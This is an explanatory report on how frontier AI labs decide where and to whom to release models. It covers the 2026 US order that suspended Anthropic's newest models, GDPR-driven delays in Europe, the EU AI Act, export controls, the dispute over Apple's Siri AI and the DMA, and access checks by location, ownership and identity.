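# How frontier AI labs plan releases when countries and customers make conflicting demands

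## Who decides where an AI model is available

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. When a lab has a model ready, it must decide which countries and customers get it, when, and in what form. Laws, government orders, informal requests and customer contracts together form a release regime, the set of conditions that determine whether, when and to whom a lab may offer a model in a given place. Until recently these regimes differed mainly in how strict they were, but since June 2026 some of their demands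 have been incompatible. Labs rarely publish their internal release plans, so the evidence consists of what they did, what they said in public, and what outsiders have inferred, which are not equally reliable.

### What "released" means

A model that "is out" in Germany may be available there in several ways. Most readers will think of the consumer app, the chat window in a browser or on a phone. Software companies care more about the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Large firms often buy the same model through a cloud company that resells it, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In all these cases the model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers that the lab or its cloud partner controls. A lab can also publish the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make it work, as a file for anyone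 to download and run.

These channels can open in the same country at different times, so any count of delays has to specify the channel. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compared 375 releases. It found that the web app for Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached EU users 71 days late, although the API opened there on the same day as in the United States. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, 2026, Anthropic opened its own app and API worldwide at once and promised the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". According to Commey (2026) in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release policies, the Chinese model Kimi K3 opened as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and its weights followed eleven days later.

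Under the EU AI Act, a lab places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways to do this. Even internal use can count if it is essential to a product for third parties or affects people's rights in the Union. A lab therefore does not avoid the Act just by withholding its consumer app. The law firm BCLP reads the Commission's guidelines as also treating a lab as a provider when it sells only to another company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe, unless the lab has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU.

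A model can also be legally available in a country where few organisations are able to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing can be a barrier even when a model's weights are free to download, because somebody has to supply the computing infrastructure to run them.

Who decides where a model is available depends most on whether anyone can withdraw it after release. A provider of hosted access can watch for misuse, cut off a single customer, or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did on the day the order arrived. Nobody can do this with copies of the weights on other people's machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible, and adds that users can remove the built-in safeguards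 fairly easily. An open-weight release in one country is therefore close to a release in every country, and a government that objects a week later cannot have the model withdrawn.

### The four parties

**The lab** wants revenue, safety and a good name. Commey models its private incentive as choosing the release policy that maximises π − χJ, where π is profit, J is the total harm the release causes over time (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of that harm the lab counts against its profit. If χ is zero, the lab considers only profit, and if χ is one, it counts all the harm to everyone. Reputation presumably raises χ, since a lab that the public blames for an attack loses customers.

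Anthropic set Fable 5's safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, to refuse many cybersecurity requests that it knew were probably harmless. It accepted the annoyance so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers".

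**Business customers** want uninterrupted service, protection for their data, and warning before anything changes. In June they got almost no warning, because the letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a company could lose service even if its American staff raised no access problem of their own. The firm advised clients to check, before moving to an older model, whether internal policies, promises to their own customers, limits on data handling, validation procedures or industry rules called for a new review. Some customers also want early access to new models. The criteria for it are still undefined, and another law firm, Fenwick, treats them as a competitive issue for companies that depend on adopting technology first in *What the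 New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

Regulators want information and compliance with the law, but not necessarily a later launch. The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2025. During their first year, the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces them, offered to work closely with labs that had signed its code of practice so that their models could enter the EU market without delay.

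**Security agencies** want early access to the model and want adversaries' access delayed. Early access lets them look for weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does. Delay is harder to justify than it looks, because withholding a model delays only those who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. A well-funded adversary may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model, but a small hospital probably will not.

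Commey models this by supposing that a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's baseline assumes a λ of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year of withholding, about 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would be expected to have a substitute, so the restriction would have held back the defenders more. These rates are assumptions, not measurements, and if defenders found substitutes faster than adversaries, the restriction would hold back the adversaries more. Commey doesn't conclude that labs should simply publish, because low-skilled attackers with no other route to the capability would gain almost the whole benefit of an open release, and nobody could reverse the release. Giving selected defenders a head start can help, but only if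 they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public launch.

One government can hold several of these roles at once. The US Commerce Department issued the June order, and it also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI researchers had examined Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The Department of War, through the National Security Agency (NSA), helps decide which models deserve special scrutiny, and it is also a large potential user with its own networks to defend. When a lab hears that "the government" wants something, it needs to find out which office is asking and whether the others agree.

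### The legal levers

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, store and use information about identifiable people. The EU's version is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has a broadly similar law. It applies when a lab trains a model on personal data and when users type or upload such data. GovAI identifies it as the main regulatory barrier behind late European releases, particularly where training used personal data, and found that image, audio and live video features seemed to face more obstacles than text. The law applies regardless of how capable a model is, so a modest model trained on users' posts can face more obstacles than a stronger one trained on other data.

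The EU AI Act uses the computing power spent on training as a proxy for a model's capability. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose, meaning usable for many different tasks, if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not make the provider wait for a licence. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to impose fines and seek a model's withdrawal, according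 to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

Export controls limit who may receive technology from a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system. BIS's *Part 734* defines an export as sending an item out of the country in any manner. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, called a **deemed export**. For example, letting an engineer from India read controlled source code in California counts as an export to India. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents are exempt, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains.

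The regulations fit AI services poorly. They define a "release" as a foreign person inspecting an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging technology or source code in speech or writing. Someone who asks a hosted chatbot for help with a spreadsheet may not have received technology in this sense. Greenberg Traurig nevertheless warned companies that a deemed export could occur when foreign staff use API calls, internal tools or automated agents, even indirectly. The June order, as Anthropic described it, covered access itself. Published software generally falls outside the regulations, so on their face they would restrict openly downloadable weights less than a model behind a login.

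In a voluntary pre-release review, a lab lets a government body test a model before wide release, though no law requires it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to set up such a scheme for "covered frontier models", whose advanced cyber capabilities pass a threshold in classified tests. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, which are vetted organisations that receive it early. The public may wait longer because these partners get the model first.

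The order expressly states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, and a lab may decline to take part. Even so, the law firm Crowell & Moring judged in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. Ten days after the signing, the same government used a compulsory power against Anthropic, which a lab would be foolish to ignore when deciding whether to refuse.

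Procurement lets a government set terms for a model without a new statute. A contract can specify where the model must run, who may see the data, or which uses the supplier has to permit. The lab can refuse and lose the sale. Requirements can also reach companies outside the original contract. The executive order also directed the Department of War to prioritise the cyber defence of its information systems, and Crowell & Moring expects the resulting measures to extend to government contractors. A lab that never sells to the military could then face military requirements through a customer that does.

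### Stricter demands and contradictory demands

When some parties are merely *stricter* than others, a lab can satisfy them all with one sufficiently cautious version of a launch, which includes the model, its safeguards, its data handling, its users and its date. Demands are *contradictory* if no single version would be acceptable to every party.

Many regulatory demands differ only in how strict they are, so a lab can comply with all of them by following the strictest. A lab that publishes a training summary to satisfy the EU doesn't break any American rule by letting Americans read it. If one government wants 30 days to test a model and another wants none, the lab can hold the model back everywhere for 30 days. Following the strictest rules everywhere means that the lab loses some sales and its safeguards block some benign requests.

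A lab can obey any number of bans by offering nothing, so bans alone never contradict one another. A contradiction arises only when someone also has a claim on the lab to do something, such as keep a service running, hand over a document or delete a record. Anthropic's 30-day data retention creates a small conflict with customers whose own rules forbid suppliers to keep any data. They cannot use a model that comes only with retention, and a shorter retention period would still break their rules. The June order created a larger conflict, because the US government required Anthropic to stop serving foreign nationals while customers abroad were relying on it to continue.

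Two governments' rules could also conflict directly. The AI Act requires a provider to assess systemic risks and document its testing, while the US order provides for classified assessments that agencies may share with developers. If a classified assessment revealed a serious danger, a lab might have to tell European officials about a risk whose details US secrecy rules forbade it to disclose. This case is hypothetical, but US export law provides no general exemption when a similar conflict arises over export controls. Under Part 734, complying with US export rules does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law, and obeying foreign law does not excuse breaking the US rules.

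A lab facing conflicting demands can make a version for each side if it can tell the users apart. Companies routinely sort users by country, though imperfectly. The June order required Anthropic to sort them by nationality, starting that evening, and it covered foreigners working in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

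## Privacy law and late releases in Europe, 2018 to May 2026

Before labs had to sort users by nationality, they had to sort them by country, first on a large scale in Europe. Several times from 2023 onwards, they launched a model or feature in the United States and made Europeans wait for it, sometimes indefinitely. They usually blamed European law. In June 2026, GovAI published a count of these delays and a tentative explanation for them.

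### What GovAI counted

GovAI compiled a list of 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and used public sources to assess the most likely reason for each delay or absence. The headline rates give every release equal weight, whether the model was minor or a flagship, and treat a ten-week delay the same as a permanent absence.

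By this measure, 11 percent of releases reached the EU late or never, against 7 percent for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, so the combined EU rate for the other three companies was below 11 percent. GovAI tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. In nine others, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

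GovAI's figure of 68 late releases seems to add the EU and UK cases together, so a model that came late to both is counted twice. Eleven percent of the 375 models, or about 41, were late in the EU, and 7 percent, or about 26, were late in the UK, which adds up to 68 allowing for rounding. The figure therefore doesn't show that 68 different models, or 18 percent, reached Europe late. The number could be as low as about 41, if every model that was late in the UK was also late in the EU.

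Delays rarely affected the best models. The UK never waited for a model that ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI's ranking of models across many benchmarks. The EU waited once, 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app, which is a long time because the top of that ranking changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Claude 3 Opus* page, the model ranked first of 45 at its release in early 2024 and has since fallen to 177th of 248.

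Delays also became less common over time. GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026, although labs were by then reserving a few models for vetted organisations. It suggests that US security policy may now be the larger barrier for Europeans. It also suggests that delays declined because the companies had turned from research groups into commercial businesses with compliance departments and a reason to sell everywhere, and because European regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

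The study's weakest part is its account of causes. Public sources about a company's reasons are often the company's own statements, and the report went through extensive feedback but no formal peer review. Because the study uses the United States as its baseline, it would also miss any delay in which a lab held a model back everywhere until it satisfied European regulators. And because it covers four American companies, it leaves out cases such as the Chinese app DeepSeek, which several EU countries banned over its use of personal data (Kroet, 2025, *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*).

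GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. Its data provide only a weak test of the Act, because the rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and became enforceable after the data ended. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

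### Why privacy law causes delay

The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data. For an online shop this is fairly simple, because the customer supplies an address and the shop needs it to deliver. But a language model learns from huge quantities of text that includes information about people who have never dealt with the lab. For years it was unclear what legal basis could cover training on this data.

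In May 2024, Meta sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they filled in an objection form, according to CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said the plan violated the GDPR, and Meta paused it. The disagreement was largely about whether Meta could treat a user's failure to object as permission. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Kroet that people using Facebook do not expect the company to train AI on their data.

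X, the social media platform, quietly opted its users into having their data used to train its Grok model. The Irish regulator took X to court, and the company agreed to permanently stop using EU users' public posts for training, according to *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025). Whether public posts could be used this way was still unsettled in April 2025, when the same regulator announced an inquiry into the practice. The law firm Slaughter and May listed that inquiry among the obstacles to launching AI products in the EU.

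Ireland appears so often because the GDPR gives a company one lead regulator, in the EU country where it has its main establishment, and many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland. In early 2026 a Rome court overturned an Italian sanction against OpenAI because the Irish regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, ActuIA reported. The court did not decide the substance of the case. Under this arrangement, a lab has to persuade one authority instead of 27, but an objection from that authority can delay a launch across the whole EU.

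The UK has similar privacy law and its own regulator, but it usually got products sooner than the EU. Meta's AI assistant, for example, reached the United States in September 2023, the UK in October 2024 and the EU in April 2025. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. If that is right, much of the delay came from how regulators applied and explained the law, and they could shorten that delay without changes to the GDPR.

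Images, audio and live video probably meet more obstacles than text because a face or voice can identify someone, so a lab cannot make the data anonymous by deleting names. Live features also capture bystanders. Meta at first sold its Ray-Ban smart glasses in Europe without their AI features, according to CEPA. Voice features raised another legal doubt because the AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and a model that processes speech may be able to detect emotion.

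Companies also have a practical reason to settle these questions before a launch. A company can delete stored records if a regulator objects to how it keeps them, but it may have to retrain the model if the regulator objects to the training data.

### Delaying, omitting and excluding

Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and in the EU nine months later. By April 2025 they were available in only eight of the 27 member states, and a Google executive was warning that Europeans might miss new products because of the regulatory burden. The GDPR applies in all 27 countries, so it cannot by itself explain why Google launched in only eight. Language support, a wish to start small, or differences between national authorities may have played a part.

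In autumn 2024, OpenAI launched Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people hold a spoken conversation with ChatGPT, in the UK but not in the EU. Davies (2024), in *Why OpenAI's Voice Mode, Meta's Llama and Apple's AI won't be coming*, suggested that concerns about the GDPR could be the reason. EU customers could still use and pay for the rest of ChatGPT, and OpenAI later added the voice mode there too. Fortune (2025) reported that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was still unavailable in both the UK and the EU in January 2025.

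Meta had a harder problem with its Llama models because it publishes their weights. In 2024 it kept the versions that handle images, audio and video out of Europe, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Their licence excluded the EU by granting no rights to people living there or companies based there.

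A licence of this kind is a legal barrier, but someone in Paris can obtain the file about as easily as someone in Chicago. The companies most likely to obey are those with lawyers, investors and customers who check what software they use, while a hobbyist or a criminal may not care. Ronan McGovern, who runs an AI business in Ireland, cited the Llama 4 exclusion and the late arrival of ChatGPT's memory feature as two "seemingly small" setbacks that showed what such lags mean for European startups.

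That same spring Meta brought its assistant to the EU, after answering the Irish regulator's questions. Meta could change or switch off the hosted assistant if the regulator objected again, but it could not recall Llama 4 once it was released, which may explain why it treated the two differently.

### Prudence or pressure

The companies say they are being careful, but many European policymakers believe they hold products back to make a political point and undermine the rules, according to CEPA. Bill Echikson, a senior fellow at CEPA, told Davies that legal uncertainty was the main reason for the delays, but that withholding products could also be a way to press policymakers to slow regulation. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, called withholding products "a great tactic" for companies that had long wanted the EU to remove or simplify their obligations.

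Companies use the delays in their lobbying. In September 2024 more than 50 companies, including Ericsson and Spotify, signed an open letter drafted by Meta. They warned EU policymakers that unless the GDPR was modernised, others would build on technology that Europeans would not have. In a 2026 submission to the EU's review of its digital laws, Meta again cited its own delayed products, limited features and services that it never launched in Europe. This doesn't show that Meta delayed anything to help its lobbying, since a company with real legal trouble would complain as well.

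The fall in delays is better evidence, and it suggests that labs were acting more out of prudence. Labs that were withholding models to force a change in the GDPR would probably have continued until it changed. But the delays in GovAI's data had already stopped when Markeviciute wrote *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. At that time, the European Parliament was still considering the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant partly to make EU data rules easier for AI developers. In some cases the company gave way. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in 2023 after the Irish regulator raised concerns, and launched it later that year after talks with European regulators.

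However, a failed pressure campaign could leave the same pattern. Verdi predicted in 2024 that companies might not stay away for long because the European market was too lucrative. The pressure may also have partly worked, with regulators clarifying the rules sooner because products were missing. GovAI's 56 regulatory cases do not show which explanation is right, because a lab that fears a fine and a lab that wants to protest the law would both cite regulation in public.

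Meta's high rate also fits either explanation. It owns social networks full of personal posts and photographs, so privacy law affects it more than most. It has also been unusually combative, and in February 2025 it said it was ready to take its complaints about EU rules to the US president.

People also disagree about whether Europeans lost much by waiting. Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Kroet that if a company cannot guarantee that a product respects the law, "then consumers are not missing out". Diego Solier, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, took the months of waiting as a sign that EU regulation needed recalibrating. John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, wants policymakers to consider delays when they design and apply rules, which would still let them decide that some delays are worth it.

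Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, was willing to accept some delay, saying that products might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else". The 71-day delay for Claude 3 Opus was well within that range, but the delays for AI Overviews (nine months) and Meta's assistant (about a year and a half) were longer.

### Why small firms report far more delay

In polling for The App Association (ACT), a trade group for small technology companies, six in ten small technology firms in the EU and UK said they faced delayed access to frontier AI models. The pollster, TechnoMetrica, ran two surveys, which together covered more than 1,000 firms in the EU, the UK and the United States.

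Six in ten sounds incompatible with GovAI's 11 percent, but the two figures have different denominators. GovAI asks what share of releases came late. ACT asks what share of firms experienced a delay, and a firm can say yes after a single one. Suppose that each release has an 11 percent chance of reaching the EU late, and that a firm is interested in n releases. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of them affects the firm is

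1 − 0.89^n

Across eight releases, the chance of at least one delay is about 61 percent. At the UK's rate of 7 percent, it takes thirteen releases to reach the same chance. These figures are only an illustration because they treat delays as independent, while real delays cluster around Meta and around images and audio. Clustering could raise or lower the share of firms affected, since a late model could affect anywhere from no firms to nearly all of them, depending on how many wanted it.

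The firms may also have had in mind products other than model releases by GovAI's four companies. One ACT member, for example, complained about Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control a phone from a Mac. Self-reported delays are also common under lighter rules. In TechnoMetrica's survey, 44 percent of American developers said regulation had delayed their own launches, compared with 58 percent in the EU and UK. The 14-point difference is a better indication of the effect of European regulation than the 58 percent alone.

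ACT's cost estimate is much less convincing than its survey. ACT claims that delays cost the average small technology firm in the EU and UK between $109,000 and $375,000 a year, mostly in savings missed because AI models arrived late. To calculate those savings, it multiplies median operating expenses of $1.75 million by the length of the delay, the share of firms that save money with AI (85 percent), the share that face delays (60 percent), the share of savings assumed to depend on the late models (50 percent), and a further 70 percent to allow for workarounds. For a twelve-month delay, the result is about $313,000.

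This calculation leaves out the size of the saving. In ACT's own survey, European firms that saved money with AI cut their costs by a median of 8.9 percent. If that applies to operating expenses, AI saves the median firm about $156,000 a year in total, so a twelve-month delay to some models can hardly cost it $313,000. Multiplying that figure by 8.9 percent gives a loss of about $28,000. ACT also has an interest in a high figure, because it uses the results to argue for lighter rules and faster access to models.

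### Siri AI and competition law

On June 8, 2026, days after the period covered by GovAI's data ended, Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant. It also said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple attributed this to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals work with their systems on equal terms.

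Apple and the European Commission agree on much of what happened. Apple objected in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that the DMA, as regulators read it, would force it to let any AI assistant read messages, make purchases and act across a user's apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It proposed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants use the same features more safely, and asked to introduce it gradually over 18 months while Siri AI was already available. The Commission refused, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, described the proposal as a request for an exemption of at least 18 months, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users.

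Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers. This makes the GDPR an unlikely obstacle, because it protects people on both Macs and phones. It also somewhat weakens Apple's security argument. Pixel Envy points out that the Mac is relatively unrestricted and already allows outside AI apps, with all the risks Apple describes. Apple could reply that a phone holds more of a person's private life, and that Apple would have to open the phone on terms it did not choose.

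The dispute over motive also recurred. Apple had cited the DMA when it held back its first Apple Intelligence features in 2024, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the link between that delay and Apple's stated concerns unclear. Those features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, without the years of stalemate that some had feared. Euronews (2025) later reported that Apple was keeping iPhone Mirroring and AirPods live translation out of the EU for similar reasons. Apple reportedly told the French outlet Numerama that none of its engineers were working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors. If so, Apple was waiting for the Commission to change its position, which is closer to bargaining than anything the public record shows about Claude 3 Opus or Bard.

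Apple released its new software on September 14, 2026. Three weeks later, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman estimated that Siri AI would be delayed in the EU by around five months at best, and he too saw the delay as an attempt to put pressure on the Commission (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). According to Regnier, Google's technology powers Siri AI, so Google has a stake in the outcome. A lab that supplies a model for another company's product can therefore lose access to European users because of a dispute to which it is not a party.

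## Restricting access by country, ownership and identity

To keep a model out of a country, a lab has to infer which users are there from their network connection, phone number and perhaps payment card. Labs began with simple, imprecise location checks and added checks on companies and individuals as their restrictions became more specific. Any of these checks can admit users the rule excludes or refuse users it allows, and tightening a check to admit fewer excluded users usually means refusing more allowed ones.

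### Supported countries

The coarsest way to restrict access is by country. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API. The list omits China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran, and includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions". OpenAI may suspend an account for using the API in an unlisted place or offering it to people there, so the list also restricts resellers.

A lab may exclude a country that it does not consider dangerous. When Anthropic opened its Claude app to users in 95 countries in 2023, it left out Canada, where ChatGPT was already available, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* noted.

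American labs and Chinese regulators both keep American models out of China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, and a lab that changed its mind would still have to satisfy the regulators. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes one set of Chinese rules for generative AI services, which requires detailed safety controls and prominent disclosure of what personal information providers collect. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) says the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. If that is right, a long exclusion becomes less effective because it gives local developers a protected market in which to build substitutes.

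A list of supported countries is easy for customers to understand, but it excludes a hospital in an unsupported country just as it excludes that country's army. To enforce the list, a lab also needs some evidence of where each user is.

### Network location, phone numbers and payment

The usual evidence of a user's country is the IP address, a number attached to an internet connection that lets a lab estimate the connection's location. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed that estimate, the user's time zone setting and the user's internet provider among the data the company collected.

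An IP address shows roughly where a connection joins the public internet, which may not be where the person is. If a company sends all its staff's traffic through its New York office, an employee in Mumbai will appear to be in New York. The same arrangement can lock out an employee in a permitted country if the company's head office is in an excluded one. People can also use tools to disguise their location deliberately, but a lab that blocks every connection it suspects of this will block many people who use the same tools for privacy or office security.

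Users of the Claude app must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. A phone number shows where someone took out a phone contract, perhaps years ago, so a Russian who has moved to Germany and kept a Russian number would fail this test despite living where Claude is available.

Payment details also give a lab some evidence of where a customer is based. Anthropic keeps a list of supported billing locations. When it declines a card, it tells the customer to check that the billing address matches the card's country of origin. These checks show which country's banking system the money comes from, but not who is using the account, and they can't screen people who use the free version. Most customers don't notice them, but they inconvenience travellers, recent migrants and people whose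 employer pays from another country.

Recent events in Russia suggest that such tests admitted many people. Claude has never been available there, yet from October 1, 2026, users in the country reported that Anthropic had blocked their accounts. One said he had been paying $200 a month for more than a year, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). By late November, a technical lead at a Russian firm estimated that about 90 percent of active users in Russia might have met restrictions, according to Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026). This is an outsider's guess, but it would make no sense if the earlier tests had kept Russians out.

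A more worrying failure may have occurred in China. After attacks on South Korean banks in September 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, among other software. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought, with moderate confidence, that he might be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province.

### Company ownership

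Restricting access by location does not block a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which has a local address, a local bank account and local staff. Anthropic closed this gap in September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of people or companies in places where its products are not permitted, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

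Anthropic's main reason was that the law in countries such as China can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its leaders don't want to. It feared that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that would end up serving foreign militaries. It also worried that such companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on another's answers) and then compete with American and allied firms.

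The rule covers companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* noted that it could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to show that it was making a sacrifice, and the estimate is its own, but the sum was still large for a company then valued at $183 billion.

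This was the first time a major American lab had publicly excluded companies because of who owned them, even if those companies operated in countries where it sold its products. Semafor called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI's products were already unavailable there.

An ownership test establishes who can control a customer only if the lab can trace the customer's owners. Company registries may show only the immediate owner, and "indirectly" can mean through several layers of holding companies in different countries. The 50 percent threshold also produces odd results. A Swedish manufacturer with a passive Chinese majority shareholder exceeds it, however independent the manufacturer's management is. A joint venture that is exactly half owned by a Chinese company does not, although the Chinese partner may be able to veto every decision. Anthropic could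 still exclude the joint venture under the rule's broader wording about control. That wording makes the rule harder to evade but also harder for customers to predict.

Ownership is also different from nationality. The rule allows a Chinese citizen at a French-owned company in Paris to use Claude through work, but not a French citizen at a Chinese-owned company in the same city. Many people seem to have missed this. In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explained that the rule was a year old.

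### Identity and citizenship

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for government-issued identity documents in April 2026, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. In June it added a "Verification Data" clause to its privacy policy, effective July 8. Under the clause, the company may ask people to confirm their age or identity to help keep its services "safe and secure", according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not the Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform.

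ConductAtlas, which compares versions of companies' policies, reproduces the clause in full. Depending on the verification method, Anthropic may collect an image of the document and the information on it, a photo or video of the user, a template of the user's facial geometry, and the result of the check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company uses this data to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images, but Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal.

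Anthropic published its identity verification policy on June 8, four days before the order barring foreign nationals, and had started checking documents two months earlier. These dates count against the suggestion in Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* that Anthropic might want the checks so that it could offer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again after the order. Anthropic also denied any connection with its newest models. An employee, Thariq Shihipar, said the update applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. As the Miami Herald pointed out, the policy's wording is broader than that, and Anthropic's reference to "routine platform integrity checks" doesn't sound like an appeal. Its reference to legal obligations also seems to leave room for nationality checks later, whatever Anthropic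 intended in June.

OpenAI may also ask for a government ID to confirm that a user is eligible for its services, and allows no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Its age checks reveal too little to enforce a nationality rule. Since January 2026, a model has estimated from ChatGPT users' behaviour whether they are under 18. An adult whom it wrongly takes for a minor can submit a document and a live selfie, but OpenAI then learns only that the person is an adult, as Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) explained.

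Even a full identity check may not establish citizenship. Anthropic accepts a driving licence, which foreigners living in the United States can also hold. A passport is better evidence, but a person with two nationalities can choose which passport to show. An Indian passport also won't show that its holder is a permanent resident of the United States, and the ordinary deemed export rules exempt permanent residents. Someone else may also use the account after its owner has passed the check.

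Identity checks can also reject honest users. Anthropic does not accept digital licences, temporary paper documents or photocopies, and a blurry photo or an expired card can cause a user to fail. Users who pass have handed over facial data, which they cannot change after a leak as they could a password. Illinois law, for example, protects such data as biometric information.

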